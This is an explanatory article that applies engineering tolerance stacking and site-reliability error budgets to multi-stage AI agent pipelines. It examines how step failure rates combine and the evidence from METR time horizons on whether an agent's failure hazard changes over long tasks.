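# Error Budgets and Tolerance Stacking in Chained AI Agent Pipelines

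## What are a tolerance stack and an error budget, and what is an agent pipeline?

A tolerance stack is a calculation of how the permitted deviations of separate parts combine in the finished product. Mechanical engineers use it to decide how precisely they must make each part of, say, an aircraft door. An error budget is the amount of failure a service may have over some period before the people who run it must change what they do. Software companies use it to decide how much risk they can take with a website. Developers now also build agent pipelines, in which one AI agent works on what another has produced. They must similarly decide how wrong, or how often wrong, each agent can be if the whole pipeline has to work.

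### Agents and pipelines

An agent is a language model that takes actions in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor, then reads the result and chooses its next action. It repeats this until it finishes the task or reaches a limit.

Suppose an investment firm wants a report on a company's finances. One agent extracts figures from the company's annual accounts, another calculates growth and profit margins, and another drafts the report. Each of these jobs is a stage, and the stages in their planned order form a pipeline. To extract the figures, the agent may open a file, search for the income statement, read a table and copy out a number. Each of these actions is a step, and one stage may contain dozens of steps. The table of figures then passes to the analysis agent at a handoff, where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. If the extraction agent has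 put the 2024 revenue in the row for 2025, the analysis agent can produce a false growth rate even if its arithmetic is correct.

Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reserves the term for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for systems in which code fixes the path in advance. By that definition, a pipeline with a fixed order is a workflow, even if every stage is an agent. The guide's simplest workflow is prompt chaining, in which each model call processes the output of the previous one, and code can check the output between calls.

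Researchers have built and measured such pipelines. In Barrak's *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor sees that answer and solves the question, and a critic reviews or revises the result. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline closer to office work. A research agent finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency website, a capture agent turns the page into images, and a safety agent reads the official hazard codes from the images. If a final code is wrong, the error may have come from an earlier agent that passed on something "wrong but well formed".

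### The tolerance stack

Five steel plates, each with a nominal thickness of 10 mm and a tolerance of ±0.1 mm, should form a stack 50 mm thick. If all five are at their upper limit, the stack measures 50.5 mm, and if all five are at their lower limit, it measures 49.5 mm, so the worst-case tolerance of the stack is ±0.5 mm. For *n* parts with the same tolerance *T*, the worst case is *nT*. Scholz (1995), in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review written at Boeing, says the great advantage of this rule is that every assembly is certain to fit if every part is within its limits. The drawback is that long chains require parts with very tight tolerances, and someone has to check every part.

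Five plates picked at random will rarely all be thick, though. Some will be thick and some thin, so their deviations will partly cancel. The root-sum-square rule therefore adds the squares of the tolerances and takes the square root of the sum, which gives √(5 × 0.1²), or about 0.22 mm. For equal parts the formula is *T*√*n*, which grows much more slowly than *nT*. The rule works because the variances of independent quantities add. Engineers conventionally treat a tolerance as three standard deviations of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so that 99.73% of plates fall within their limits and 99.73% of stacks fall within 0.22 mm of nominal. Using the rule means accepting that about 27 stacks in 10,000 will fall outside that range.

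Designers often work backwards from the tolerance of the whole stack to the tolerance of each part. If the stack may deviate by only 0.2 mm, the worst-case rule allows each plate 0.2/5 = 0.04 mm, while the root-sum-square rule allows 0.2/√5, or about 0.09 mm. The looser tolerance can save a lot of money in manufacturing.

But it depends on two strong assumptions, that the deviations are independent and that they are centered on the nominal value. Suppose the machine cuts plates 0.05 mm too thick on average. Each plate may still pass inspection, yet the five shifts add up to 0.25 mm, which exceeds the total deviation of 0.22 mm predicted by the rule. Scholz describes a compromise that adds such shifts in full and applies the root-sum-square rule only to the remaining scatter. If each plate scatters by 0.05 mm around its shifted average, the total is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 mm, roughly midway between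 the totals from the two simple rules. Independence is also doubtful when several parts come from the same process or when heat expands all of them at once. In industry, assemblies have failed more often than the statistical rule predicted.

### The error budget

A tolerance limits how far one object may deviate, whereas an error budget limits how often a service may fail. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), starts from the view that perfect reliability is the wrong goal. An improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and a person whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service that works 99.99% of the time from one that works 99.999% of the time.

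The product's managers set a target, called the service level objective, and the error budget is the difference between that target and 100%. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows failure for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes. *Engineering Error Budgets*, from the public handbook of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, sets a target of 99.95% over 28 days, which allows about 20 minutes.

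An error budget can count requests instead of minutes. Google usually does this because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. A system that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% can fail on 250 of them. The chapter extends the method to batch jobs and data pipelines by counting records, which is the easiest version to apply to agents. A pipeline that drafts 1,000 financial reports a month with a target of 99% has a budget of ten wrong reports.

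The figure works as a budget because using it up has consequences. Google's developers may release new versions of their software while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, they stop releases for a time and work on testing and making the system more robust. At GitLab, a team that exceeds its 20 minutes must put reliability work ahead of new features, and exceeding it three months in a row can bring further restrictions. Failures outside a team's control also count, so a fault in a shared database can push many teams over budget at once. When more than five teams are over, GitLab's engineers look for a common cause before they issue the monthly report.

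A plain count also treats all failures alike. Google compares an address-book application that fails to load some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. The number of errors may be the same, but in the second case the right response may be to take the whole service down.

### Graded deviations and pass/fail errors

The plates' deviations are amounts that add up, and some errors in an agent pipeline behave the same way. If the extraction agent rounds revenue to the nearest million, the figure is slightly off, and one can calculate how far the rounding moves the growth rate. This is a graded deviation. If the agent copies the revenue of the wrong year, the figure is wrong, and what matters is how often that happens. This is a pass/fail error, and its probability is the error rate of the step or stage. Error rates can't simply be added, because eleven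 stages with error rates of 10% would then have a 110% chance of failure. If stages fail independently, their chances of success multiply.

This difference matters most for the root-sum-square rule. The rule gives a smaller total than the worst case because a thick plate can offset a thin one, but pass/fail errors seldom offset each other. A revenue figure from the wrong year, entered into a faulty formula, gives a correct growth rate only by luck. A later stage can correct an earlier one, and Barrak counted these "repairs" as well as "harms", in which a later stage spoiled a correct answer. But repairs depend on how well the later stage finds errors, not on the rule's √*n* factor.

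A limit turns a graded deviation into a pass/fail error. A plate that measures 10.11 mm is 0.11 mm too thick, and it becomes a reject when an inspector applies the limit. People who test agents also apply limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes binary scoring, in which every check must pass, and weighted scoring, in which the combined score must reach a threshold. Scholz notes that an engineer can learn much more about the whole output of a process from a sample of actual measurements than from a sample of go/no-go results. A log that records only whether each stage passed is go/no-go data, so a team can learn less from it than from a log of measurements.

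### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's results vary between runs of the same task. To measure this, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The benchmark tests customer-service agents with simulated customers. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can identify the attempt that worked. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

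To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task *n* times, counts *c* successes, and computes the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With 15 successes in 20 runs and *k* = 3, 455 of the 1,140 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is about 40%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that because success probabilities differ between tasks, each must be raised to the power *k* before averaging. In their toy example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 80% of the time on another that makes up the rest. Its average success rate is 35%. Raising 0.35 to the fifth power gives 0.5%, but the true chance of five successes in five attempts at a randomly chosen task is 8.2%, nearly all of it from the easier task.

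Real agents show the same pattern on a larger scale. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts. It passed 241 tasks (47.5%) on all 20 attempts and failed 106 every time. If every task had been equally hard for it, its chance of passing a given task 20 times in a row would have been about 0.03%. Models with similar averages can also differ in consistency. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeeded on 58.3% and 57.4% of attempts, but Astra passed 231 tasks all 20 times and Kimi-K3 only 68.

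Neither measure describes a pipeline directly, because each of the *k* attempts starts the same task afresh, while each stage of a pipeline does a different job using the previous stage's output.

### Where the comparison strains

An engineer can measure a plate's thickness with a micrometer and use the drawing to work out how much the whole assembly moves when one part is off by a given amount. Text has no single dimension to measure, and no drawing shows how a vague sentence in the analysis affects the finished report. Anthropic points out that what counts as comprehensive or even correct research depends on its purpose, and that experts may disagree. Measurement is more reliable when the work leaves a state that a program can check. Li and colleagues compared the final contents of a database with the required contents, and their results also show that outward signs are a poor guide to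 success. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% had ended cleanly after at least one action meant to change a record.

A stage also has no fixed error rate, because the rate depends on the input. In the chemicals pipeline, Tunctürk and colleagues tested a safety agent that ran on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. It failed on none of 20 runs with chemicals that carry a single hazard statement, and on 30 of 70 runs with chemicals that carry several. All 30 failures came from three chemicals, on which the agent failed every one of its ten runs. If one chemical in five carries a single statement, these results imply an error rate of about 34%; if four in five do, about 9%. Nine chemicals are far too few to trust either number, but the dependence on input is hard to dismiss. Barrak found it across subjects, with older models working alone. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-4o by 12 percentage points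 on logic questions and trailed it by 16 on programming questions. In a pipeline, the input to most stages is the output of the stage before.

Independence, already the weak point for steel plates, is also a weak point for agents, because several components can fail together for one reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Two stages that run on the same model, for example, may misread the same ambiguous table heading. Using different models only partly solves this because, as Tunctürk and colleagues observe, the agents often still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. Adding copies of the last agent doesn't help when an earlier stage passes every copy the same false input. It is harder to say what fraction of the failures in a given pipeline is shared. Tunctürk and colleagues did not measure this fraction directly, so they recalculated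 their results for values from none of the best agent's failures to all of them.

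## How do the failure rates of single steps combine?

### The product rule

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, whatever happened at earlier steps. It gets two steps right with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ. If a run succeeds only when every step is right, its success rate is 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that it drops below one half at 69 steps. For a small error rate ε, the success rate falls to one half after roughly 0.69/ε steps, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can take about ten times as many steps before reaching that point (693 steps at 99.9%).

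Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied this arithmetic to language models, which produce answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) argued that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. He concluded that such models "are doomed" and cannot be fixed without a major redesign. LeCun (2024) showed the same slide at Harvard, and PPC Land, a news site, reported that he was still making the argument in September 2025.

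The formula assumes that an error at one token does not change the chance of an error at another, and that later tokens cannot correct an earlier error. LeCun called the first, independence, "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats whether both assumptions fit real systems as an empirical question. Theorists still use the second assumption. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that two texts never get closer as they grow longer, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error.

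Critics soon challenged the assumption that errors can only accumulate. In the discussion under a forum post, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one commenter observed that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The chance of error can therefore fall after rising, which (1 − *e*)ⁿ does not allow. This refutes the assumption but doesn't show how often models recover, which matters most in practice. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) examines the separate assumption that errors are independent, and finds the formula tight only when they are.

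Even if its assumptions hold, the formula puts no limit on a chain without a value for *e*. To get half of its 10,000-token answers right, a model would need an error rate of about 0.007% per token. The formula doesn't determine whether a model can achieve that rate.

In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) apply the rule to a purchasing agent that finds suppliers, compares them, asks about customization, negotiates, pays and checks the delivery. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole six-step purchase succeeds 53% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 26% of the time. They blame the environment more than the model, since search results and prices on websites built for people change from one visit to the next.

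### Limits that need no independence

Without independence, the error rates of the stages no longer determine the success rate of the pipeline, but they do confine it to a range. Take ten stages that each succeed 98% of the time, and 1,000 runs. Each stage spoils 20 runs. In the worst case no two stages spoil the same run, so 200 runs are lost and 80% succeed. In the best case all ten stages fail on the same 20 runs, and 98% succeed. In general:

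- The success rate is at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates (or zero, if the sum exceeds 1).
- It is at most 1 minus the largest error rate.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the two-step version, which statisticians call the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The product rule gives an 81.7% chance that all ten stages succeed, very near the bottom of the range.

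The lower limit on the success rate corresponds to worst-case stacking. Error rates add up because every failure might hit a different run, just as plate tolerances add up because every plate might be thick at once. Assuming independence more than doubled the deviation allowed for each plate, but it makes little difference for a few reliable stages. If ten stages must succeed together 95% of the time, the worst-case rule allows each stage an error rate of 0.50%, and the product rule, which assumes independence, allows 0.51%. A team with such a pipeline therefore loses almost nothing by planning for the worst case.

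If a chain has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the steps' error rates add up to 100%, and the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

The limits still assume that a failed stage always spoils the run. They also require each stage's error rate on the inputs it receives in the running pipeline. This rate may differ from the stage's component score, which comes from a test on correct inputs.

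### Jobs of unequal difficulty

Steps can be dependent even if no step influences any other. Suppose every job in a pipeline has 100 steps. Half the jobs are so easy that every step succeeds, while in the other half each step succeeds 98% of the time. The average step succeeds 99% of the time, so the product rule gives a job success rate of 36.6%. But all the easy jobs succeed, and so do 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13.3% of the hard ones, which makes the actual rate 56.6%. The error comes from averaging the success rates before raising them to a power, which Milletarì and Kundu warned about for repeated attempts.

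The prediction is too low because failures cluster in hard jobs. A hard job may fail at several steps, but the first failure already spoils it. The same number of failed steps, spread evenly over all jobs, would spoil more of them. The gap between the predicted and true success rates widens as jobs get longer. At 500 steps, the product rule predicts 0.7%, while the true rate is still 50% because the easy half never fails.

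Ding and Wang prove a general version of this for steps that share some hidden condition, such as the state of a browsing session. If good sessions tend to be good throughout, the chain can succeed more often than the product of the average rates. They also claim that success must still fall exponentially unless some share of sessions is perfect, but this is too strong. Suppose no session is perfect, but the success rate per step is spread evenly between 98% and 100% across sessions. Then 43% of sessions get through 100 steps, 5.0% get through 1,000 and 2.5% get through 2,000. Doubling the length of a long chain only halves its success rate, because the surviving sessions are increasingly the very good ones. The product rule with the average rate of 99% gives 0.004% at 1,000 steps.

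How much this applies to a pipeline depends on how varied its jobs are. If a team logs the difficulty or type of each job along with the result of each step, it can multiply the steps' success rates within each type and then average across types.

### The exact rule, and why confidence scores don't multiply

There is a product that is always exact, provided that a run succeeds only if every step does. It is the chain rule of probability:

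P(all succeed) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × P(step 3 succeeds, given that steps 1 and 2 did) × …

Each factor is a success rate among the runs that are still sound. In the mixed workload above, the first step fails in 1% of runs. By the hundredth step, most of the hard jobs have already failed, so that step fails in only 0.24% of the runs still sound. Multiplying the 100 success rates gives 56.6%, the correct success rate for the whole chain.

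The chain rule is hard to apply to long runs because each step's failure rate must be measured on runs that passed every earlier step, and fewer of those remain as the run goes on. If 1% of the remaining runs fail at each step, a test that starts with 1,000 runs has about 370 left for measuring step 100 and about seven for measuring step 500.

Multiplying an agent's confidence scores for each step can give the wrong chance of success for the whole run, even if the scores are calibrated (steps given a score of 80% succeed 80% of the time). Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose two steps both succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying its scores gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails,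 the scores are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the run can never succeed.

Two steps in a pipeline could each work on half the inputs but never both work on the same one. If the extraction agent only handles accounts in English and the analysis agent only handles accounts in French, each may do well on half of a mixed set of companies, but no report will be right.

Redefining success avoids the problem in the second example. Lin and colleagues consider a label that counts a step as successful only if the run can still end well. Step 1 then fails even on heads, because heads guarantees that step 2 will fail, so a score of 50% for step 1 is no longer calibrated. But nobody can assign this label from the step alone, because it depends on how the rest of the run could go, which is what the multiplication was supposed to estimate.

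Lin and colleagues also work out how far the product of the stages' overall success rates can be from the truth. It depends on how strongly each step's success correlates with the run having been sound until then. If *R* is the share of runs still sound before a step, *p* the step's overall success rate and ρ that correlation, the success rate among sound runs exceeds *p* by

ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √((1 − *R*)/*R*).

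A stage with an overall success rate of 98% and a correlation of 0.1 succeeds in 98.5% of sound runs when 90% of runs are still sound, and in 99.4% when only half are. Weak correlations therefore matter more as a chain gets longer. But the resulting limit on the total discrepancy soon becomes useless. In a typical case with 20 steps, correlations of about 0.13 are enough to push it above 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

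The sign of these correlations is more useful. If none is negative, the product of the steps' overall success rates never exceeds the chain's real success rate. Lin and colleagues found positive correlations in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents act through text. So when the product of an agent's confidence scores is far above its real success rate, positive correlation alone can't explain the gap, and the scores themselves are probably too high.

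### Does correlation make long chains fail faster?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that errors are positively correlated because "a confused agent tends to stay confused", and that success therefore falls faster than the product rule predicts. The conclusion is mistaken, because positive correlation has the opposite effect.

They consider *T* steps, each with error rate ε, and suppose that the failures of any two steps have covariance ρε². (Here ρ is a scaling factor, not an ordinary correlation.) They correctly calculate the variance of the number of failed steps, which contains a term that grows with the square of *T*. From this they conclude that the probability of no failure is at most

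exp(−ε*T* − ρε²*T*(*T* − 1)/2).

The average number of failures per run is ε*T*, whether or not the failures are correlated. A larger variance around the same average means more runs with many failures and, generally, more runs with none.

A two-step example shows that the formula's maximum success rate is wrong. Suppose each step fails in 10% of runs, with a covariance of 0.01 between the failures. Independent steps would both fail in 1% of runs, and the covariance raises this to 2%. At least one step then fails in 10% + 10% − 2% = 18% of runs, so both succeed in 82%, compared with 81% for independent steps. The formula gives a maximum of exp(−0.21), or about 81.1%, which is below the true rate of 82%. For the ten stages that always fail together, the formula's maximum is 34% and the true rate is 98%.

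A pipeline can succeed less often than it would with independent steps even when every pair of steps is positively correlated. Suppose each of three steps fails 10% of the time, any two fail together in 1.1% of runs, and whenever two fail the third does too. Every pair is positively correlated, yet all three succeed in 72.2% of runs, slightly below the 72.9% for independent steps. The condition in Lin and colleagues' formula, which compares each step with the whole run so far, does guarantee a higher success rate.

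Khanal and colleagues also ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. Counting a long task (30 minutes to two hours) as four short ones, they predict 0.758⁴ = 33.0% for long tasks, but the model managed only 22.2%. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks, some by a wide margin. Mistral 24B, for example, reached 62.6% against a predicted 29.5%. On medium tasks, counted as two short ones, six of the ten did worse than predicted. The multipliers are rough guesses, and a step in a long task may be harder than a step in a short one, so these results can't establish much about correlation in either direction.

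The remark about confused agents may still be right. If one error ruins the run, five more errors afterwards don't change the success rate. Confusion lowers the success rate when it keeps the agent from recovering from the first error, and a model can represent that only if it allows recovery.

### Adding recovery

Wang and colleagues describe a run with three states. It is sound, in error, or failed for good. At each step a sound run has a 3% chance of falling into error. A run in error has a 5% chance of failing for good and a chance *r* of becoming sound again, and otherwise it stays in error. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Starting from a sound state, 100 steps give these results:

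| Recovery rate per step (*r*) | Not failed for good | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| 25% | 63.9% | 58.0% |

The last column is the one to compare with an end-to-end success rate, because a run that is still in error when it stops delivers a wrong result. With no recovery, the value in that column is 0.97¹⁰⁰, the same as under the product rule.

Recovery has such a large effect because it can repair an error before the error becomes permanent. When the recovery rate *r* is 5%, repair and permanent failure are equally likely to come first, so half of all errors become permanent. At 25%, only one in six does, and the long-run chance of permanent failure per step is about 0.5%, compared with about 3% without recovery. Halving the rate of new errors to 1.5%, with no recovery, would leave 31.3% of runs without a permanent failure after 100 steps, about as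 many as a 5% recovery rate would at the original error rate.

The decline remains exponential as long as some errors are permanent. With *r* at 25%, half the runs have failed for good after a little over 150 steps. If every error could be repaired, the curve would instead level off, with about 89% of runs sound at any given moment. LeCun's conclusion therefore holds only if some errors can't be undone. Agents can make such errors, for example by sending an email to the wrong person. But many of their mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, are easy to reverse.

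An agent can sometimes recover from a failed step by repeating it. In Ding and Wang's purchasing example, retrying each failed step once would raise the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% and that of the whole purchase from 53% to 94%. These figures assume that the agent notices every failure and that the second attempt is independent of the first. Ding and Wang caution that time, cost and rate limits allow few retries in practice, and that a fixed number of retries must cover more steps in a longer chain.

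The recovery rates of real agents are much less certain. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding agent, running on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The agent could recover, but an error made later success less likely. In their own study, they had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A deviation was flagged during 31% of them, but no response fully removed the faulty information or plan. The sample excluded any run in which an agent fully repaired its mistake and went on to succeed, so the recovery rate over all runs must be higher than the sample suggests.

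## Does the risk of failure stay constant as a task gets longer?

The product rule gives every step of a run the same chance of failing. Reliability engineers call this a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far, never changes. An agent's hazard rate could instead fall if the agent makes most of its mistakes early, while it is still working out what the task requires, or rise if a long record of earlier work confuses it. A failure rate measured on one-hour jobs therefore may not hold for a five-minute stage or a ten-hour one.

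### METR's time horizon

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI models. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, using 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, all of which a program could score.

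As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each agent, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of that time. Written in terms of the time *t* itself, the curve is

S(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If β is 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came very close to this. Its success rate was 50% at 59 minutes and 80% at 15 minutes.

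Horizons doubled about every seven months at that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The human times behind these figures are uncertain. METR averages the successful human attempts at a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without that simplification. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

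### A constant hazard and a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. If an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*), where *t* is the task's length and *h* is the time horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time.

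A constant risk of failure per minute is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. One 60-minute task is then exactly as risky as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed, so it doesn't matter how the work is divided. This model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged that the model's curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

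People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would lower that to about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their own mistakes, but Ord also noted that the human data combined people of different ability, which could produce the same curve.

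### The declining-hazard reading

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A reanalysis by Gus Hamilton the month before had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, rises with time if *k* is greater than 1, as in an aging machine, and falls if *k* is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, which means the hazard falls by about a quarter each time *t* doubles. The estimate for people was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard at all times, but *k* had hardly changed.

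Compared with a constant hazard and the same time horizon, a falling hazard makes an agent more likely to succeed at tasks longer than the horizon and less likely to succeed at shorter ones. An error budget usually concerns the shorter ones, because a stage that succeeds only half the time is of little use. The table gives the longest task that an agent with a 27-hour horizon could do at each required success rate. The figures are only illustrative, because the Weibull shape of 0.6 comes from older models. The last column uses METR's type of curve, with β chosen so that it falls as steeply as the Weibull curve at 27 hours.

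| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds | 6.5 minutes |

All three curves agree at 27 hours, but their 99% horizons range from 84 seconds to 23 minutes. For the ten-stage pipeline to succeed 95% of the time, each stage had to succeed about 99.5% of the time. To meet that requirement, each stage could last about 12 minutes under a constant hazard, or 26 seconds under the Weibull curve.

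Ord reports an even larger gap between the fitted curves, with the Weibull curve giving a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Both curves fit the observed results about equally well. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible a priori, but concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a further reason to distrust these extrapolations. It used 228 tasks and 26 models, and let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Two of the three 99% horizons in the table fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time is a poor guide to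 an agent's risk. A team with a strict error budget therefore has to test its agent on tasks as short as its stages. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 successes in a row.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Ord's revision uses a curve drawn across many tasks to describe how the hazard changes within a single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't be used this way, because differences between tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even if it stays constant within every task. Differences between jobs distorted the product rule in a similar way.

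METR's own curve is an exact example. Suppose each task has a constant hazard λ, so that an agent survives to time *t* with probability exp(−λ*t*). Suppose also that these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*, so that most are low and a few are very high. The average of exp(−λ*t*) over all tasks is then 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), which is METR's curve with β equal to 1. The overall hazard falls to half its initial value by the time horizon *h*, because the remaining runs are increasingly on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

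Zhao generalizes the argument by giving each task a difficulty *Z* that multiplies its hazard. The chance of success on a task of length *t* becomes exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *k* now describes a single task. The shape of a Weibull curve fitted across tasks is then only a lower limit on *k*. A shape of 0.6 can arise from any *k* of 0.6 or more, so the hazard within a task may be falling, constant or rising. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet the usual fit gave a shape of 0.53.

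### What repeated runs add

If an agent's successes are concentrated on certain tasks, as Claude Opus 5's were, it succeeds twice on the same task more often than its average success rate suggests. Repeated runs therefore show how much tasks of the same length differ. METR's agents are quite consistent. All of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a statistical model that assumes independent runs, according to figures from Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites.

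This consistency is evidence about the hazard. If tasks of equal length differ a lot, mixing them must make the overall curve much flatter than the curve for a single task. Zhao uses this to estimate *k*. If one run succeeds with probability exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), two runs both succeed with the square of that probability, which equals the chance of succeeding once on a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. Succeeding twice on a one-hour task is therefore as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task if the hazard is constant, a 3.2-hour task if *k* is 0.6, or a 1.4-hour task if *k* is 2.

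Measured horizons suggest a *k* above 1. Merlet Echavarría, whose study Zhao discusses, found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary time horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. The observed ratio corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6.

Zhao then applied the method to METR's two overlapping public sets of results. In more than 600 versions of the analysis, no model had a 95% interval containing only values that imply a falling hazard. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, all five in the older set and nine of ten in the newer one had intervals containing only values that imply a rising hazard. GPT-5, for example, had an estimated *k* of 2.2 in the newer set, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.8.

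These results are fragile, though. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, and dropped those whose times it had estimated, all ten intervals in the newer set were consistent with a constant hazard. Runs launched together may also share a fault, such as a server problem, which would make an agent look more consistent than it is and raise the estimate of *k*. In comparisons using only runs from different batches, the hazard still rose for all five models in the older set, but for only three of the five that could be checked in the newer set. The method also assumes that difficulty per minute varies no more among long tasks than among short ones.

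The value of *k* would determine whether splitting a task makes success more likely. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, and the task is split in half between two agents, with the second starting from a correct intermediate result. With a constant hazard, the chance that both succeed is still 50%. With *k* at 2, it rises to 71%, because neither agent works long enough to reach the riskier later hours. With *k* at 0.6, it falls to 40%, because the second agent goes through a risky start too.

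### The same steps inside a longer task

That calculation assumes that each half of a 27-hour task behaves like the beginning of a task. We can't confirm this from METR's data, because METR never runs the first hour of a two-hour task as a separate task. Longer tasks may come with longer instructions or larger codebases, which could make even their first minutes harder. Success rates would then fall quickly with task length, and the repeated-run method would show a rising hazard even if the hazard stayed constant within each run.

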